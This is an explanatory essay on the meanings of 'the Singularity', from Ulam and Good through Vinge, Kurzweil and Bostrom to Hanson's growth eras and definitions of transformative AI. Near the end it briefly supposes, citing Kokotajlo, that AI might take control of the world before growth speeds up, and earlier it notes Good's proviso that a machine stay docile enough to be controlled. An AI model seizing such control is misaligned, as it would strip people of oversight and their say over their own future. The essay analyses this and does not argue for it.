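# What "the Singularity" Means: A New Era of Faster Growth, or Growth That No Longer Needs Human Labour

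## What does "the Singularity" mean, and where does the word come from?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology. Writers have used the word since the 1950s but have never agreed on what would break. Some have meant that human affairs could not continue as before, some that people would no longer be the most intelligent, and others that the future would become impossible to predict or that the pace of change would shift abruptly. The disagreement now matters in practice because people in the AI industry say the Singularity is under way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year.

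Two definitions describe the Singularity as a change in the economy. Under the growth-era definition, it is a sudden, lasting jump in the economy's growth rate, like the earlier jumps of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Under the labour-free growth definition, it is the point at which the economy could keep growing without human labour.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word for technological progress is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's affairs could not go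 on as before. He was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Ulam did not mention thinking machines or give a date. His sentence comes straight after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so the singularity seems to threaten the way of life people know.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already written of "singular points" in human affairs in the nineteenth century. He meant moments so delicately balanced that a push too slight to notice decides the outcome, such as when a rock is poised on a mountainside or a little word sets off a war. The outcome is therefore unpredictable, but Maxwell's idea did not involve acceleration.

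I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and slightly more again on a baby Newton. This last machine would be educated, taught how it was built and asked to design a larger and far more economical one, and Good predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) developed the idea into an argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave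 human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In this account, the break comes when humans lose their intellectual lead, and the argument doesn't depend on any claim about how fast the economy would grow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It reached print in January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning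 point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He was complaining as a novelist that a writer could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only by putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

Vinge (1993) made the fuller case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge based the argument for a break with the past on speed. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran them faster still would create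 a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", so a great surge in output would not have counted by itself. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, and he listed this technological unemployment among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity. The labour-free growth definition treats the extreme form of something close to this symptom as the Singularity itself.

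The word soon took on a looser meaning. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, also excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a speaker describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised a similar idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and dated the event to 2045. His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Anders Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The tools from one stage of progress help to make the next, so capability grows exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it and growth continues. In a passage that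 appears in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil argues that people fail to foresee this because they expect the future to move at the pace they have most recently known. He also predicts superhuman machines, but he bases his forecast on the pace of change.

### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value goes to infinity. Two formulas for growth, one with a singularity and one without, show the difference.

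A quantity equal to 2^t after t years doubles every year. It reaches 1,024 after ten years and has thirty-one digits after a hundred, but it has a definite value at every date. The quantity 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed date, grows differently. If T is year 100, the quantity is 0.01 at year 0, 0.02 at year 50, 0.04 at year 75 and 0.08 at year 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and since 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 100, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. The singularity is at year 100, where the formula becomes 1/0, which has no value.

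Growth of the 1/(T − t) sort is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with size. Sandberg gives a general equation that covers both cases:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, X′ the speed at which it increases, g a positive constant, and φ (phi) a measure of how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, as with 2^t. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date T. With φ = 2 and g = 1, for example, the solution is 1/(T − t). Sandberg quotes economists who rule out values above 1 on principle, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He answers that a formula can fit the present and the near future well and still fail later, when forces it leaves out become dominant before T.

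Kurzweil's law, as stated above, has no singularity in this sense. Exponential growth becomes enormous but never reaches infinity, and the same is true when the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

Hardly anyone who uses the word means it literally. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and regretted that the name had encouraged critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word with two analogies in notes for a talk. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Later commentators have tended to pick one analogy. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the mathematical account, while Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces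 the metaphor to black holes, whose outer boundary hides what happens inside. The early texts support both. "Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point where a function behaves even more wildly than 1/(T − t) does near T, and Ulam and von Neumann would both have known it. Vinge's first column makes the comparison with a black hole.

### Three attempts to sort the meanings

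In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that a graph of it looks vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the human level will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can now foresee what happens past a certain point. If the first two came true and the third did not, people could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom thought the choice between these descriptions was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another.

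Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition, because if nobody could know anything about what follows the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to steer towards a good version of it. He also thought that some things were foreseeable, for instance that competing superintelligences would behave in part as economic reasoning predicts. In a mailing-list message of the previous year, headed *Re: Black Goo*, he had suggested calling the limit of foresight "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the immense acceleration. Vinge softened his position. In a 1995 interview, preserved by Elon University, he had said that things after the Singularity were "completely unknowable", but by 1998 he was describing progress only as "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The economic definitions require the future to be at least partly understandable, because they assume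 that output, growth and work will still mean something after the Singularity.

Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the field into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating Change**, with Kurzweil as its main advocate. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let a forecaster date future inventions with fair precision.
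- **Event Horizon**, Vinge's school. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that predicting such a mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that intelligence which can improve intelligence closes a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop it.

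Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. They contradict the Event Horizon by making any prediction about that period. They also contradict the Intelligence Explosion by assuming that progress will still run at the speed of human engineers.

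Yudkowsky also argued that a school of thought about the Singularity needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. He rejected an old proposal that the Singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows, because nothing seemed to follow from it. The growth-era and labour-free growth definitions both have premises, though either premise could be false. The growth-era definition rests on the premise that past jumps in growth are evidence about a future one, and the labour-free growth definition on the premise that machines can do every task that growth requires.

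Sandberg's 2010 overview has the longest list. It contains nine meanings, and he noted that many writers combine several of them.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economic growth and social change go with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
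| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example one in which artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics |
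| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

Sandberg thought the main groups of meanings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, a division close to Bostrom's. He added that people can also misunderstand one another about whether a singularity would happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and whether it would unfold on the timescale of computers or of history. Some writers care about the moment itself, others about its uniqueness in history, and others about the long trend leading up to it.

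### Growth rate, doubling time, gross world product and labour share

We need a few terms to place the economic definitions on this list. Gross world product is the value of all the goods and services the world economy produces in a year. If the world had only two countries, one producing goods and services worth 60 and the other 40, gross world product would be 100. If it rose to 103 the next year, after adjusting for changes in prices, its growth rate would be 3 percent.

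Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate. At 1 percent a year the economy doubles in about 70 years, at 2 percent in 35 and at 3 percent in a little over 23. The estimate is less accurate at high rates, such as 30 percent a year, where output actually doubles in about two years and eight months. Doubling times are useful for comparing distant periods because "every 700 years" is easier to picture than "0.1 percent a year".

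A high level of output is different from a high growth rate. Suppose a new machine lifts the imaginary world's output from 100 to 200 in one year, and output then rises to 206 and about 212 over the next two years. The world is twice as rich, but growth is back at 3 percent. The growth-era definition requires the jump in the growth rate to last, so this example doesn't meet it.

The labour share is the part of total income that pays for human work. If workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income and the owners of machines, land and buildings receive the other 40, the labour share is 60 percent. It is only a loose measure for the labour-free growth definition, which concerns what the economy could do without workers. People might go on earning wages for some time after the economy could manage without them.

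### Where the economic definitions fit

Neither economic definition has its own entry among Sandberg's nine. Accelerating change is the closest to the growth-era definition, since it includes economic growth, and the phase transition shares the idea of a sudden shift from one settled state to another. But accelerating change can be smooth, with no sudden jump, and a phase transition need not affect the growth rate. The growth-era definition, which the economist Robin Hanson developed, also drops the assumption, shared by most users of the word, that the Singularity would be the first of its kind. In his 2005 notes, Vinge lists agriculture, fire and the printing press as possible comparisons, but suggests that the closest is the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

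Eden went further than Sandberg, arguing that every careful account of a Singularity arriving by the middle of this century has the same three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He counted Hanson's growth measure as one version of acceleration. The three ingredients can fit a future jump in growth if smarter machines cause it, but they can't fit the earlier jumps, since the first farmers had no superintelligence. Either the start of farming was not a singularity, or superintelligence is not part of the definition. A writer can also accept this history of growth without adopting the word, as Bostrom does in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. He describes a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last, and then sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the name of the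 Singularity.

The labour-free growth definition is closest to the emergence of superintelligence and to the version of the phase transition in which artificial minds succeed humanity. It differs from the emergence of superintelligence because it concerns whether production as a whole needs human labour, rather than how capable the best mind is. An economy might manage without workers by using machines no cleverer than the people they replace, if there were enough of them and they could do all the necessary jobs. And a superintelligence might exist for years in an economy that still relied on people to build its power stations.

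It also doesn't require acceleration. Sandberg's paper shows why a threshold can matter on its own with a model he calls linear takeover, in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount each year. If human ability is 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, they match humans in year 18 and surpass them in year 19, without any change in their rate of improvement. Someone looking only for acceleration would miss this crossing, although surpassing human ability is not yet the same as running an economy without people.

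## Why did Robin Hanson call agriculture and industry singularities?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, called agriculture and industry singularities because each made the human economy grow many times faster than before, and the faster growth lasted. He presented the evidence in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) and again in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". In his account, growth was fairly steady within each era and then switched to a rate 60 to 250 times as high. Each switch took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The move to farming took a few millennia, while the hunting economy had been doubling every quarter of a million years. The move to industry took a few centuries, while the farming economy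 had been doubling every 900 years.

Hanson first used "singularity" for a future event. In June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he discussed what explosive economic growth would require. In March 2000, in a mailing list post titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he said that his paper on growth modes more or less predicted a singularity within a century. By June 2008, in the blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he was counting perhaps four that had already happened: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

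### Two million years of output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson relied on a reconstruction by the economic historian Brad DeLong. In *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (1998), DeLong combined estimates of population with estimates of output per person. For most of history, extra output fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population is a fair guide to output. Earlier researchers had used population alone, and Hanson was the first to study output over such a long span, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

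Hanson's series has 54 data points, but only two are older than 10,000 BC. He took both from research on early human populations, which put the number of people at about 10,000 two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. If roughly four million people were alive at the end of the hunting era, these estimates imply that the population doubled every 220,000 years at first and every 250,000 years later. That is consistent with steady growth, though so few points would miss any long booms and collapses in between.

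The modern figures include a large adjustment for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by another factor of four. He also published a series without this adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted one. Multiplying by four adds two doublings, so the adjustment accounts for two of the ten doublings Hanson counts for the industrial era.

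The table gives the rounded figures from the IEEE Spectrum article, with the doubling times converted into yearly growth.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, from about 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | – | 9 |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 0.08% | about 250 times | 7 |
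| Industry, from a few centuries ago | 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times | 10 |

Hanson leaves fire, writing and computers out of the table because he thinks they did not change the growth rate of the whole economy. Most inventions only help sustain the growth rate of their era. He suggests that a new era becomes possible once the old economy reaches a certain size or density. For example, farming may have needed enough hunters living close together, and industry enough farmers.

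### Fitting the eras to the data

Hanson tested whether a few constant growth rates could reproduce the whole series. His simplest model adds together several economies, each growing exponentially. The total can move from one steady growth rate to a faster one even though no single economy speeds up. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15 years. After 75 years the new economy has reached 32, only 3 percent of the total, so overall growth is still slow. After about 150 years the two are equal. After 225 years the new economy makes up more than 96 percent of the total, which now doubles almost every 15 years.

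Hanson fitted the model using errors on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 percent error counts the same for a tiny prehistoric economy as for a modern one. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent. The best simple hyperbolic curve, which had fewer numbers to adjust, had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* complains that Hanson, like most writers on the subject, did not measure quality of fit systematically.

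Three of the four exponentials correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other has a doubling time of 58 years, was the largest from about 1730 to 1903, and matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there because a simple sum makes the industrial revolution too abrupt. He therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

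Here x is the old mode of growth, y is the new one, and a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, C is almost exactly the larger of x and y, so the switch is nearly instant. As a falls towards 0, the transition takes longer. Hanson interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that the two complemented each other, each making the other more productive.

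With this formula, three modes were enough to fit the data with an average error of 1.7 percent. The doubling time was 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The value of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry.

The overall growth rate in this model is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one. When the parameter *a* is 2.4, farming's weight rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in under three farming doublings, or about 2,400 years. When *a* is 0.094, industry's weight takes about 67 industrial doublings, or a little over 400 years, to rise as far. The transition to industry therefore took fewer years but many more doublings, and in that sense it was smoother.

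Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming pushed hunting aside, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology was often useful on farms. This is plausible, but the statistical support is weak. The CES model's total squared error was only 8.5 percent smaller than that of the four-term sum. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the CES model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

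The CES model also implies that industry would not overtake the older mode until 2020. That makes sense only if much of the modern economy outside farming belongs to the old mode. Hanson suggested that the new mode might really be science, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. A participant in the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* offers a simpler explanation. Industry reached different countries at different times, so the change looks gradual in figures for the whole world. If that is right, the low value of *a* partly reflects how slowly industry spread, and is weaker evidence of how well farms and factories worked together.

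### How fast the next era would be

To forecast another era, Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would resemble the earlier ones. If growth sped up 60 times, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months, and the economy would become 16 times as large each year. If growth sped up 250 times, the economy would double about every 22 days and become about 100,000 times as large each year.

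The doubling time Hanson gives in IEEE Spectrum, "somewhere from a week to a month", does not follow from the other numbers in the article. The mismatch probably comes from his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the programmer Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. In it, Hanson explains that the transition to industry is unfinished and the economy is slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years. This is the 6.3 years of the CES model. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 gives 9 days, and dividing by 60 gives 38 days, which is roughly a week to a month.

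If the range did come from this calculation, it combines two measures of industrial growth. The factor of 60 comes from comparing farming's doubling time of 900 years with industry's 15. If industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, it grows about 144 times as fast as farming, and a jump of that size would shorten the next doubling time to 16 days, the upper end of the range in both the 2004 essay and the CES version of the paper.

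Hanson's forecasts had changed before then. In a June 1998 mailing-list message headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. This wide range resembles the results of the four-exponential model, which counts the 58-year mode as an era and so includes two much smaller jumps.

| Forecast | Doubling time it starts from | Next doubling time | Size of the economy after one year, if it starts at 1 |
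|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's message, June 1998 | 15 years | 1 month to 4 years | 1.2 to 4,000 |
| Hanson's paper, four exponentials | 15 years | 18 days, 37 days, 1 year or 4 years | 1.2 to 1 million |
| Hanson's paper, CES model | 6.3 years | 9 to 16 days | 7 million to 1 trillion |
| Hanson's 2004 essay | about 6 years | 7 to 16 days | 7 million to 5 quadrillion |
| IEEE Spectrum, as printed | 15 years | a week to a month | 4,000 to 5 quadrillion |
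| IEEE Spectrum, recalculated from its own figures | 15 years | 22 to 91 days | 16 to 100,000 |

The recalculated range has the better starting point. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, and there is little sign that the economy is approaching that rate. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Hanson himself says in the 2008 article that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003.

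The size of the jump is just as uncertain, because the two economic transitions give only two examples. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* accepts Hanson's way of measuring a singularity but points out that the jumps might be shrinking. Agriculture sped growth up by a factor of 250 and industry by 60, about a quarter as much. If the next factor is a quarter of 60, or 15, the economy would double once a year. The author preferred this pattern because if every jump multiplied growth by the same factor and every era had the same number of doublings, infinitely many eras would fit into a finite time, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth. Hanson did not expect infinitely many eras either. He thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

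Hanson was often cautious about the forecast. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The magazine article opens more boldly, predicting that the next break will be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson later explained on his blog that the last draft he sent in had said only that it "may" be "just as dramatic". *A note on historical economic growth* says there are no very strong reasons to expect growth eras to follow a pattern, but that Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

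### When the next era would begin

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, it doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and has doubled ten times so far under industry. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition is already overdue. Hanson also considered the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, he wrote, the next transition should come by about 2075.

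This date also fits badly with a 15-year doubling time, because six more doublings from 2008 would end in 2098. The paper's CES model, in which growth is still speeding up, gives 2072, so Hanson seems to have relied on the shorter doubling time here as well.

Small differences in method shift the estimated date by decades. Hanson's sum of exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, depending on which earlier era he used for comparison. The CES model gave 1976, 1996 and 2072. When he counted only the doublings that a mode completed while it was dominant, the dates became 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth-rate estimates.

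The transition would be short. In the 2004 essay, Hanson imagined a world economy growing at 6 percent a year in 2040 and then changing as gradually as it had during the industrial revolution. Growth would rise in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation, then reach 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. Anyone who waited for clear evidence before preparing would have only a few years left.

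### Why the cause would have to replace human work

Hanson ruled out most possible causes of such a jump by appealing to diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a huge improvement to one makes the tractor only slightly better. Improving one part of a rich country's economy has a similarly limited effect, because farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small share of economic activity. Even radical nanotechnology, he thought, would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10 percent of American output.

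Suppose a sector makes up 10 percent of the economy, and an invention makes everything it produces free. The workers and equipment no longer needed there could raise output in the other sectors by about 11 percent, but only once, and growth would then return to its old rate.

Human time and attention are different because every sector needs them. Hanson estimated that wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He had reached a similar conclusion from investment theory in 1998. According to the abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, a technology could quickly move the world into fast growth only if it greatly raised the return on even the worst investment project people expected to undertake. It would therefore have to improve almost every kind of investment.

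Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries without causing a jump of this kind. To explain why the future might be different, Hanson pictures all the tasks in the economy as a landscape. The higher ground represents tasks where people have a greater advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing. The sea covers the tasks that machines do better, and the shore represents tasks that people and machines do equally well. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the sea rises.

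Automation takes some tasks away from workers, but it often makes the tasks that machines can't yet do more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more. So far, the gains have outweighed the losses. Because the economy still needs people for the remaining tasks, slow growth in the number of workers holds back growth in output.

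Hanson's forecast of a sudden jump in growth depends on whether many of the tasks people still do are about equally hard for machines. If they are, a small further improvement will let machines do a huge number of them almost at once. In 2008 he thought this would probably happen through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. An emulation should be about as good as a person at most mental tasks, so machines would become able to do most of them at about the same time. Machines with a more uneven mix of strengths might take over tasks a few at a time, which would make a sudden jump less likely.

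Once machines had taken over the tasks on the plateau, Hanson expected growth to speed up for three reasons. Factories could build machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And a larger computer industry would improve computers faster. The first effect is far too small to produce a 60-fold jump, and Hanson does not quantify the other two in the article, although he had separately built a formal model of machine labour.

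When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked why the economy would absorb brain emulations any faster than computers, since Hanson had concluded elsewhere that it takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. The picture of the sea suggests an answer. Ordinary computers still left many essential tasks to people, so growth depended on the supply of people. Machines that could do those tasks would remove most of that limit, though companies would still need time to install them and reorganise around them.

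Hanson condensed the argument in a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can double the stock of machinery in a few weeks or months, but extra machinery is of little use without extra workers. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so. This growth would not require an intelligence explosion. Hanson expected the fast growth to come first, because an intelligence explosion might have to wait for machines at least as smart as people.

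Hanson defines a singularity by the change in the growth rate, so farming and industry both qualify, even though people continued to do the work. He treats the replacement of labour as the likely cause of the next singularity, but machines would not have to take over everything. People might keep some jobs, for example if rich customers still wanted human servants and entertainers, and wages for those jobs could even rise.

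A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* thought the comparison with the past was misleading because farming put nobody out of work and people who lost their jobs to industry could find others, whereas AI would take most of the economy out of human hands. Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, calls such common disputes over which past events make a fair comparison "reference class tennis". The objection concerns how well the past predicts the next jump and does not affect Hanson's definition. By that definition, an economy that ran entirely on machines but still doubled every 15 years would not have gone through a new singularity.

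## What does "comparable to the industrial revolution" commit a definition to?

A technology could change human life as much as industry did without making the economy grow any faster. Hanson's definition excludes such a change, but the scale definition includes it, because it covers any change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers who use the scale definition usually speak of "transformative AI" instead of the Singularity. They commit to a size of change, but the industrial revolution was large in several ways, and they often don't say which one they mean.

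### Defining AI by its consequences

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. A funder comparing causes needs to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and these two revolutions were the most significant developments he could think of.

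For that purpose it did not matter whether a machine had feelings or could do everything a person can. A system that excelled at research but could do nothing else would not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has to manage any intellectual task a human can. It would still be transformative if its discoveries changed the world enough.

Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

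- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

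The first and third descriptions still depend on deciding what counts as a comparable transition. The second avoids this by describing what machines can do, which the shorter definition was meant to leave out. The second description is also close to the labour-free growth definition, but weaker. Machines that could do half of the work of 2016 might leave the other half to people, and people might move into jobs that did not exist then. Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

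Most people misunderstood the short definition, according to a later clarification from Open Philanthropy. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to imagine something much smaller. The clarification therefore plotted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A footnote adds that the industrial revolution's effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. AI's effects might similarly be settled decades before anyone could measure them, so a definition based on consequences may identify transformative AI only in hindsight.

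### Turning the comparison into a number

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, needed a more exact definition of transformative AI for a 2020 draft report forecasting when it would arrive. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated that world output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850. The same acceleration today would raise growth from 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent.

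The definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable (quoted in full in Kokotajlo, 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*). If governments banned the software from most industries, actual growth might stay at 3 percent and the software would still qualify. Filan suggested that the definition might be too vague to work with because it specifies so little about the program itself. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, and therefore estimated for the forecast when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would raise growth as much as the definition requires if people used copies of it everywhere.

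Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving set the threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30 percent a year, the top of Cotra's range. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing Cotra's forecast of an approximately 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. In the historical series he used, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03 percent in 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Reaching 30 percent would be another tenfold increase, and the last one took about five centuries.

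A threshold for yearly growth can also count a recovery as a breakthrough. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 90 the next year, growth would be 50 percent, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year.

The number ten depends on which dates are compared. Cotra compared growth before 1700 with growth soon after 1850, when much of the world had not yet industrialised. Hanson's 60-fold jump comes from comparing the whole farming era with the modern economy. Both are reasonable ways to measure the industrial revolution, but they differ by a factor of six.

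Kokotajlo preferred Cotra's threshold to the rival practice of waiting for the first year in which world output doubles. But he thought both relied too much on output, because AI might take control of the world before growth sped up. That would surely be a larger change than the industrial revolution, and a forecaster watching growth figures would miss it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, kept the idea of scale without choosing a growth rate. They complained that nobody had explained what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be, and looked for what large technological changes have in common. They concluded that such changes are practically irreversible. For example, nobody could now abolish electricity without catastrophic loss of life. The changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach)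 and extremity (how much they alter).

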